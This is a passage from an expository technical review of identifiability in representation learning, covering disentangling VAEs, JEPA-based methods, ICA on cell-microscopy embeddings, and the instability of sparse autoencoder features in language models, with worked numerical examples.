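Video provides another source of information, because most properties of a scene barely change from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot. Klindt, Schott and colleagues built SlowVAE on this observation in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). SlowVAE trains on pairs of neighbouring frames and assumes that the change in each factor follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. In effect, the loss penalises the sum of the absolute changes in the code.

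If only size changes, by 1, the sum of the absolute changes along the axes is 1 when size and wall colour have separate axes, and 1.41 when those axes are rotated by 45 degrees. If both factors change by 1, the rotated axes give the lower sum, 1.41 compared with 2. Which axes give the lower sum therefore depends on how often factors change alone. If the changes are independent and follow a Laplace distribution with an average absolute value of 1, the expected sum is 2 on the separate axes and 2.12 on the rotated ones. If the changes are Gaussian instead, the expected sum is the same at every angle.

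Under the Laplace assumption, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign. Klindt and colleagues also found evidence that the horizontal position, vertical position and size of segmented objects change sparsely in natural videos, so this assumption has more support from real data than most.

However, Klindt and colleagues chose which quantities to measure. In a video of cars on a diagonal road, changes would be sparser along the image's diagonals than along its rows and columns, so SlowVAE's objective would favor the diagonals. They also leave open what happens when the model's assumptions are wrong. SlowVAE scored low on the images that Zietlow and colleagues altered, which shows that its guarantee doesn't protect a trained model from small changes in the pixels.

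### Pairs that share factors

Pairs of images can help even if they aren't neighbouring frames. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), by Locatello, Poole and colleagues, proves that it is enough to know how many factors differ between the two images, not which ones. If one dimension held the sum of size and wall colour and another held the difference, changing only the size would change both dimensions, even though only one factor differs. The pairs must also vary in which factors they share, because size and wall colour couldn't be separated if they always changed together.

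The method that they built, Ada-GVAE, doesn't receive the count and has to guess which factors a pair shares:

1. It encodes both images, which gives two clouds in every latent dimension.
2. It computes the KL divergence between the two clouds in each dimension.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
4. Wherever the divergence is below the threshold, it treats the dimension as shared and replaces both clouds with one that has their average mean and average variance.
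5. It decodes both images and applies the beta-VAE loss.

In this example, two images differ only in the ball's size, which drops from 1 to −1. Every cloud has a spread of 0.1, and all dimensions unrelated to size or wall colour have a divergence of 0.

| Axes for size and wall colour | Divergences | Threshold | Dimension averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 200 and 0 | 100 | Wall colour |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 150 and 50 | 75 | The second blend |
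| Rotated by 45 degrees | 100 and 100 | 50 | Neither |

With separate axes, averaging changes nothing, because both images have the same wall colour. With axes rotated by 30 degrees, averaging removes part of the size difference. The decoder then draws two balls whose sizes differ by 1.5 instead of 2, in front of walls that differ in colour by 0.87. The reconstruction error rises, so training moves away from this code.

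At any angle between about 35 and 55 degrees, the method averages neither blend, so there is no extra error. For such pairs, the averaging step does not rule out an even blend (45 degrees), although the theorem does. Something else, such as the VAE's independent noise, has to favour separate axes.

Locatello reports in his thesis that Ada-GVAE consistently outperformed six unsupervised methods when the number of shared factors varied randomly from pair to pair, which Michlo and colleagues call the more realistic case. It usually worked best with β = 1, so it didn't need the strong information penalty that beta-VAEs rely on. Its scores were highest when only one factor changed per pair, and they approached those of a plain beta-VAE as more factors changed.

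These experiments drew their pairs from benchmarks with known factors. Someone with ordinary photographs has to find pairs that differ in only a few properties, and can't easily confirm that they do. Ada-GVAE still depends on its reconstruction loss, as its failure on XYSquares showed.

### Restrictions on how factors act

Simon and colleagues assume that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions and that every combination of factor values is possible. They use neither pairs nor a side variable. The first condition alone is not enough, because a ball's position on a field can be described by distances along the sides or by distance and angle, and both descriptions meet that condition.

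To see what the second condition adds, take two codes for the same images, each with two dimensions, and suppose that both meet the conditions. If we rescale every dimension to run from 0 to 1, each code fills a square. The proof then compares the two squares:

1. At any image, the two dimensions of each code change the pixels in perpendicular directions. One pair of directions is therefore a rotation or reflection of the other, apart from scale.
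2. The translation from one code to the other must send edges of the square to edges. Moving along an edge changes only one dimension, so it must also change only one dimension of the other code. On the edges, the codes can differ only in the order, sign and scale of their dimensions.
3. A further assumption extends this to the interior. If the rotation doesn't vary when either factor changes alone, to any order of derivative, it must not vary when they change together. At a corner it varies along neither edge, so it doesn't vary at all. Because the functions are also real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, the rotation must then be the same everywhere.

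The two codes are therefore the same up to relabelling, even if the factors are correlated. If the factors are independent, their range can be unbounded, but at most one may be Gaussian, and the map to images must behave regularly at the extremes.

Under this argument, the axes depend heavily on the borders of the dataset. If dSprites had kept every shape inside a diamond instead of a square, a shape at the far right could have had only one height, and rows and columns would have failed the second condition. The two diagonals would have met both conditions, so under the theorem they would have been the axes.

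Images do not always meet the conditions. Moving a shape sideways and moving it up have nearly perpendicular effects, but many other pairs of factors do not. Suppose a ball covers a quarter of the picture, turning up a lamp adds the same brightness to every pixel, and lighter paint adds brightness only to the ball. The cosine of the angle between these two effects is √0.25 = 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart.

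The brightness of the ball's pixels and the brightness of the background would be perpendicular axes. But they can't vary freely. A bright lamp lights up both the background and the ball, so a bright background never appears with a black ball. Neither pair of axes meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Simon and colleagues describe perpendicular effects as a criterion for what counts as a concept, not as an empirical property to verify in each dataset. By this criterion, lamp and paint would not be two concepts if we measure their effects in pixels, a conclusion few people would accept. For the second condition, they give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated but can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain. They concede that a particular dataset may contain no such room. The proof also assumes continuous factors, so it doesn't cover the three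 shapes in dSprites.

Besides their experiments with normalizing flows, they trained beta-VAEs with a flexible noise distribution instead of noise that is independent in each dimension. Over ten random seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3D Shapes. The drop agrees with what Rolínek and colleagues found when they allowed correlated noise, and is evidence that a preference for perpendicular directions helps on these two datasets. Enforcing this preference efficiently for large images is still an open problem.

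### Training without reconstruction

Some recent models have no decoder. One kind, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), encodes an observation and predicts the code of a related one, such as the next frame of a video. An extra loss term prevents it from giving every observation the same code. In LeJEPA, this term pushes the distribution of codes towards a standard normal.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, build on a theorem about LeJEPA from earlier the same year. It assumes that the factors are independent standard normal variables that all drift at the same rate:

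$$z^{+} = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $z^{+}$ contains the factors in the next frame, $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. If the codes are standard normal and the codes of neighbouring frames are as close as possible, the code must be $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

Nonlinear codes do worse because they are harder to predict from one frame to the next. With $\rho = 0.9$, a factor has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the next frame, but its square has a correlation of only 0.81. Rotations of the factors are all equally predictable.

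This result is an example of *linear identifiability*. The code $\hat z$ equals $Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$, so a linear formula can recover every factor, but each dimension may still mix all of them. *Component-wise identifiability* is stronger. It requires each dimension to be a single factor, up to order and sign:

$$\hat z_i = s_i\, z_{\pi(i)}, \qquad s_i \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without touching a nearby knife. If one dimension mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that dimension moves both.

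### Using the footprints of factors

The method that Zheng and colleagues propose, also called DSReg, looks for the right rotation in the observations, since the distribution of the codes contains no trace of it. They define a factor's *footprint* as the set of observed variables that it affects anywhere in the data. A dimension that mixes two factors usually affects everything that either of them affects. DSReg therefore looks for the rotation with the fewest links between dimensions and observed variables. Here are the counts for two factors and three pixels:

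| Footprints | Links with separate axes | Links with mixed axes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixel 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixels 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixels 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

The count separates the factors into their own axes whenever their footprints (the parts of the picture they affect) differ, even if one footprint contains the other, as with a lamp that affects the whole picture. Some earlier conditions of this type excluded that case. The count can't separate factors with identical footprints.

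The theorem also assumes that effects don't cancel in the same proportion in every image. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 show the ball and pixel 3 shows the background. The lamp and the paint break the assumption if they each add the same amount of brightness to the ball. Changing their difference alone then leaves the ball unchanged and affects only the background. The rotated axes have four links and the correct axes have five, so the criterion would select the wrong ones. This wouldn't happen if the lamp multiplied the brightness of the paint, because the proportion would then change from image to image.

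DSReg works on a trained model. It samples codes, fits a small linear regression around each one to estimate how the observations change with the code, and then searches for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute effects. This sum is easier to minimise than the count, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can select different rotations.

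In simulations, DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly when their footprints differed. When two factors had identical footprints, it found the plane containing both but not the individual axes, as the theory predicts. On encoders trained from rendered images, it matched a rotation fitted with labels, while PCA and ICA left the factors mixed. DSReg has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

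The theory is hard to apply to raw pixels. In dSprites, a shape can appear almost anywhere, so across the dataset its position, size and rotation all affect nearly the same pixels, even though their effects differ in any single image. Zheng and colleagues allow a fixed preprocessing of the observations, which could make the sets of affected variables more distinct, but someone has to choose that preprocessing.

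Training on pairs can also reduce the ambiguity of a JEPA, though not always down to single factors. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one group of factors stays the same and the other may change. The method is guaranteed to separate the two groups, but it leaves the factors within each group mixed. The guarantee fails if some combination of the changing factors never varies within a pair. For example, if viewpoint and lighting always change in a fixed proportion, another combination of the two stays constant within every pair, and the model can wrongly group it with the unchanging factors.

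### The same axes every time, or the right ones?

Runs of a method can agree with each other without finding the true factors. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation *statistically identifiable* if every optimal run produces the same one, up to simple changes such as a rotation. They call it *structurally identifiable* if every optimal run recovers the true factors. Both definitions allow a small error $\epsilon$.

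They prove that statistical identifiability needs few assumptions about the world. Suppose the model's outputs are the same in every run, and the decoder never stretches or shrinks small distances in the latent space by a factor of more than $1 + L$. Two runs then have the same code up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The bound grows quickly at first. The square root is 0 if the decoder preserves distances exactly, 0.14 if it distorts them by 1%, and 0.46 at 10%.

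Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by applying linear ICA to the codes after training. They first whiten the codes, which makes the dimensions uncorrelated with equal variance, and then rotate them towards independent, non-Gaussian directions. The resulting axes are close to the true factors if those factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into images nearly preserves distances, and the model reconstructs perfectly. The method can't work if the true factors are Gaussian, as LeJEPA's theorem assumes, so a user has to know which assumption fits the data.

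The recipe worked well for plain autoencoders, which normally separate factors badly. The table shows modularity, which measures, from 0 to 1, how far each dimension encodes only one factor.

| Method | Average of four datasets | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

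ICA more than doubled the autoencoder's score on 3D Shapes but hardly changed it on MPI3D, which here consisted of real photographs. The VAEs were better at encoding each factor in a single dimension, with average scores of 0.55 and 0.59 compared with 0.40. Nelson and colleagues also used labels to select the models, so the table shows the best each method can achieve.

ICA made separate runs more alike, but not identical. Nelson and colleagues compared it with the rotation that best aligned two runs, which they could compute only by matching the two runs' codes for the same inputs. ICA achieved about 25% of the improvement from that rotation for two small language models, 40% for two image classifiers and nearly 60% for two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

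### Cell microscopy

Nelson and colleagues then applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for images of stained cells. Biologists use such images to see how disrupting a gene affects cells. But images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and experiments, and these *batch effects* can hide the biological ones.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell disrupted cells from normal ones and tested it on plates of cells that were not in the training data. Each score below is the probability that the classifier ranks a random disrupted sample above a random normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

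| Disrupted gene | Original codes | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA gave the best score for all six genes tested, although it improved on whitening alone by only 0.004 to 0.025. The randomly rotated codes are a useful control because they contain the same information as the ICA codes. Rotation affects the score because the classifier consists of decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time. ICA also concentrated the information about the disrupted gene in fewer dimensions.

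This is evidence that some axes are more useful than others on real data. It doesn't show that the ICA axes are the true biological factors, because nobody has a list of the true factors to compare them with. The codes could separate biology from batch effects fairly well and still mix several biological processes on each axis.

### Does a proof help if nobody can check its assumptions?

Most of these assumptions are hard to check on the data that people care about. Testing whether factors act in perpendicular directions requires knowing the factors, which the method was supposed to discover. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their assumption about distances is hard to test.

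Good performance can't replace such a test. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this by adding an irrelevant number to a classifier's internal representation and having the final layer ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but the representation now contains information it lacked before. He concludes that claims about a representation need further assumptions or direct measurement.

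A proof can still help people collect better data. The iVAE theorem shows that a second studio is useless if it changes all the variances equally, and the results for pairs show that lighting and viewpoint must not always change together. An assumption about the experiment is also much easier to check than one about hidden factors. For example, researchers who photograph the same cells through two microscopes know that the cells are shared because they set up the experiment themselves.

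It also matters how badly a guarantee fails when an assumption is only roughly true. For SplitJEPA, the changing factors leak into the constant group by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared disagreement within pairs and $\mu$ measures how much the least variable combination of changing factors varies. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.1 when $\mu = 1$ and 1 when $\mu = 0.01$. A bound of 1 allows a changing dimension to replace a constant one entirely. The user can measure $\varepsilon$, but $\mu$ depends on the hidden factors.

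Comparing training runs can reveal some failures without labels. If several runs reach the same loss but their axes differ by more than a theorem allows, then either one of the theorem's assumptions is false or training did not reach the optimum. A small set of labelled images can test the axes directly, whichever theorem motivated the method, but only for the labelled factors.

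## Are the features found inside language and vision models arbitrary too?

When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to name because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to rewrite the activations in terms of a much larger set of directions, which are often easier to name. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists examples ranging from the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model to barbers and the shadows of dogs in vision models. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so we can ask again whether the data determined them.

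### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector of activations $x$, computes a longer list of numbers $f$, and rebuilds the vector from it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, usually of length 1. A *feature* is one entry of $f$ together with its direction, and the *dictionary* is the set of all directions. Training minimises the average of

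$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S(f)$ is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the absolute values in $f$. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

Unlike a VAE, an SAE adds no noise, and it has far more features than its input has dimensions. A typical SAE for the small language model GPT-2 has 16,384 features for 768 activations, and 64 features are active at a time.

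The sparsity penalty favours some axes over their rotations in the same way as SlowVAE's penalty on changes between frames. Suppose "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions of length 1 in a model's activations. When only "red" is active, at strength 1, the penalty is 1 if the features align with these two directions and 1.41 if they are rotated by 45 degrees.

The order reverses for a red circle with both properties at strength 1. Two separate features give a sparsity penalty of 2, but a single "red circle" feature gives only √2 ≈ 1.41, because that is the length of the two directions added together. In a TopK SAE, merging the features frees one of the $k$ places.

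Whether the merged feature appears depends on how often red circles occur and on the size of the dictionary. Suppose an SAE already has separate features for red and circle, with room for one more. A "red circle" feature would reduce the loss by 0.59λ on every red circle. A feature for a property the dictionary lacks, such as stripes, would reduce it by about 1 − λ on every striped object, because it removes a squared error of 1. At λ = 0.1, the merged feature reduces the total loss more only if red circles are about 15 times as common as stripes. But a growing dictionary eventually covers the common properties, and then merged features start to reduce the loss more than features for the rarer properties that remain. If red and circle always occurred together, giving them separate features would not reduce the loss.

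### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every object with six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active for each object.

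One study compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, to find out what larger SAEs learn. It moved features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features lowered the error because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest direction in the SAE with 768 features had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Other features raised the error because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a "red circle" feature would resemble separate features for "red" and "circle".

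Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large one, to see whether the directions were made of parts. The second SAE described each direction with about four parts on average. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When another language model was given only the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

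But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein feature may be specific to Einstein. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-2 uses the whole feature or its parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### When one property implies another

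A "red circle" feature takes up an extra place in the dictionary, because the SAE still needs "red" and "circle" for other objects. Merging takes no extra place when one property implies the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE with one feature for "starts with S" and one for "short" can represent the word by activating both. It can also add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switch the general feature off for this word. It still has two features and reconstructs everything, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 by the same arithmetic as before.

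In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* and report it in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One SAE had a general feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", and a feature for that word fired instead. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on labelled tokens to find the model's own direction for an initial S. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of that direction as the general feature usually does.

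To test whether this affected the model's answer, they switched off the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter. This hurt the answer far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

They tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, more often in larger and sparser ones. Smaller dictionaries can have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated properties, much as a VAE does.

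In one of their experiments, an SAE had a single feature and the data had two properties. The first was active in 25% of inputs, and the second was active in a fifth of those and never alone. The feature pointed mainly at the first property but also contained the second, at about a quarter of the strength. We can derive this number. With no sparsity penalty, the best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

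$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is what PCA would find if it did not subtract the mean. This eigenvector is tilted 13 degrees towards the second property, a ratio of 0.24. A stronger penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the second property never makes the feature fire on an extra input.

They call this mixing *hedging*. To look for it in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new features. If the old features had contained pieces of the missing ones, training with the new features should remove those pieces. The old features shifted along the new directions by more than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and the shift was largest at 4,096 features and below.

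A smaller dictionary therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that general features come first, also reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues got a better balance by tuning the weight of each level, although both problems remained.

### Changing only the random seed

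The features also differ between training runs, whereas absorption and hedging could in principle produce the same wrong features in every run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two SAEs had the same training text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers paired the features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

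Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But it still lets matched directions be about 45 degrees apart. The merged "red circle" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with "red", so these two would count as a match. So a feature that counts as shared can still have a somewhat different meaning in each run.

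Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when dictionaries were larger or more features were active, and more overlap when training was longer. SAEs with an absolute-value penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with this penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to see which features change. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and features only had to match in their decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

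Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns in the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features from different runs also spanned similar subspaces, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that the SAEs choose different axes within a shared subspace, as the linear beta-VAE did when given points from an evenly filled square. But the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 of 768 dimensions, so we can infer little about any one feature from knowing the subspace.

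A feature can also be easy to describe and still depend on the seed. One SAE in Paulo and Belrose's study had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature would fire. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10, and was described as being about characters inside longer words.

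### Changing the training data

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. The table shows two kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token, and ReLU uses the absolute-value penalty.

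| Training vectors | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million vectors reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features would stay the same with more training data. It is also weak evidence of this when a feature has the same partner in both pairings. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller training set responded to medical topics, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

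These numbers may not isolate the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and that they used each vector only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the SAEs with less data may also have trained for less time. In two of their three example pairs, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same initial weights. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree even less.

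The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Picking vectors that were far apart, instead of a random sample, raised the average vector length by 19% to 29%. In 79% of comparisons, the resulting features were easier for a language model to describe, but the reconstruction got worse. A less representative sample can therefore lead to a better description score.

### Assumptions built into the architecture

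Hindupur and colleagues relate this to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, since an SAE also succeeds only if its built-in assumptions match the structure of the data. They worked out what three common designs assume. In a ReLU SAE, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept must be separable from the others by such a boundary. JumpReLU SAEs, which add a learned threshold for each feature, assume the same. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but because the number is fixed, the design assumes that every concept takes up about the same number of dimensions.

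Some concepts break these assumptions. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts take only one. In tests on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE, SpaDE, that found some of them. They conclude that SAEs are not interchangeable, because each can find concepts that another misses.

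A circle also shows why sparsity doesn't always determine which directions an SAE finds. SAE features can't be negative, so covering a plane takes at least three directions, for example 120 degrees apart. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, we can rotate all three directions together by any angle without changing the average reconstruction error or the average sparsity penalty, so where they point depends on the random seed.

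With a larger dictionary, the SAE could give each day its own direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions, as standard SAEs do, with methods that treat them as points. The first kind recovers the circle using directions that span the plane containing it, while the second uses points along the curve. So the method partly determines whether Tuesday is a concept of its own or a position on a "day of the week" concept.

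A more basic worry is that a feature may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still got plausible automatic descriptions of the features. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find features for common tokens or groups of tokens. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the concept in training.

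### Making features more consistent

Researchers have proposed several ways to make SAEs agree with one another. Archetypal SAEs, by Fel and colleagues (2025), tie the dictionary's directions to typical examples in the data, which limits how much the directions can vary. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, others have matched features to target firing rates, ranked features in a fixed order of importance, or trained SAEs on text that the language model itself generated, because outside text may contain material unlike anything the model has learned to handle.

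Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it briefly. It was more stable than a standard SAE, explained almost as much of the variance, and performed comparably on a benchmark. But when they trained such SAEs further, some features moved to less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

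None of these methods shows that the consistent features are the right ones. If every run learns "red circle", the runs agree perfectly, but Nelson and colleagues emphasise that agreement between runs is different from agreement with the truth. A shared starting point can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect this contributed to an earlier study's success in matching features between layers.

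Comparisons between separately trained language models avoid this problem to some extent. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Lan and colleagues (2024) that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. Nelson and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some similarity. With unlimited data and perfect training, language models of the same design reach the same representation just before the output, up to a linear transformation. This transformation maps each direction to another, so if one model represents text as a sparse sum of directions, the other does too. This suggests there could be something stable to find, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds it.

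### Can theory guarantee the right dictionary?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it. However, the proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that all best solutions have the same features. The second assumption is the point in question, and it fails for data that evenly fill a circle.

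In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what we can recover about hidden variables without strong assumptions. They allow a nonlinear map from hidden variables to observations and don't require the hidden variables to be independent. Their method favours solutions in which each hidden variable affects few observed ones, which is similar to DSReg's use of footprints.

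Suppose one measurement depends on an object's redness and the brightness of the light, and another depends on its roundness and the same brightness. The theorem then implies that no two of these three variables can mix. If both measurements depended on redness and roundness, those two could remain mixed with each other, but the theorem would still separate the pair from variables that affect only other measurements. When different measurements depend on varied enough sets of hidden variables, every hidden variable becomes identifiable.

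The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs. It assumes a smooth map that loses no information, and such a map can't have more hidden variables than observed ones. An SAE for GPT-2 may have 16,384 features for 768 activations. Linear dictionary learning, the theory behind SAEs, can handle more features than activations, but only under conditions that keep different sparse codes distinguishable. It also assumes that the activations are sparse sums of directions. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a linear model can capture the nonlinear structure inside large networks.

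### What one labelled feature can show

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that fires on deceptive statements and labels it "deception". If the examples used to choose the label are representative, text on which the feature fires strongly is often deceptive. The feature not firing is much weaker evidence that text isn't deceptive. A more specific feature, perhaps for false promises about money, may have absorbed part of the concept, as the "short" feature absorbed "starts with S". The label also doesn't show that the model treats deception as a single unit, or that another SAE would represent it with a single feature.

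Labelled examples can reveal such gaps if they include some that weren't used to choose the feature's label. The researcher should count how many deceptive statements the feature misses and how many a linear classifier trained on the same activations misses. Chanin and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did worse than such classifiers, even when the classifiers had very few training examples. A classifier may be the better tool when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

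Training more SAEs with different seeds shows whether the feature depends on the run. A feature that reappears in half of all runs would turn up in all of five new ones only about 3% of the time, so even a few runs are informative. The researcher should report how similar the matching directions are, because a match with a similarity of 0.5 may represent a different concept. Changing the dictionary size and the type of SAE is a stricter test, because "deception" can then split into several features or merge with a related concept such as fiction.

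The researcher can test whether the model uses the feature by switching it off and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This test needs a control because, in the experiment with "short", the feature's effect on spelling came from a small component that its label didn't mention. Another useful control is to run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If an equally convincing "deception" feature appears there, the wording of the examples is enough to explain the feature.
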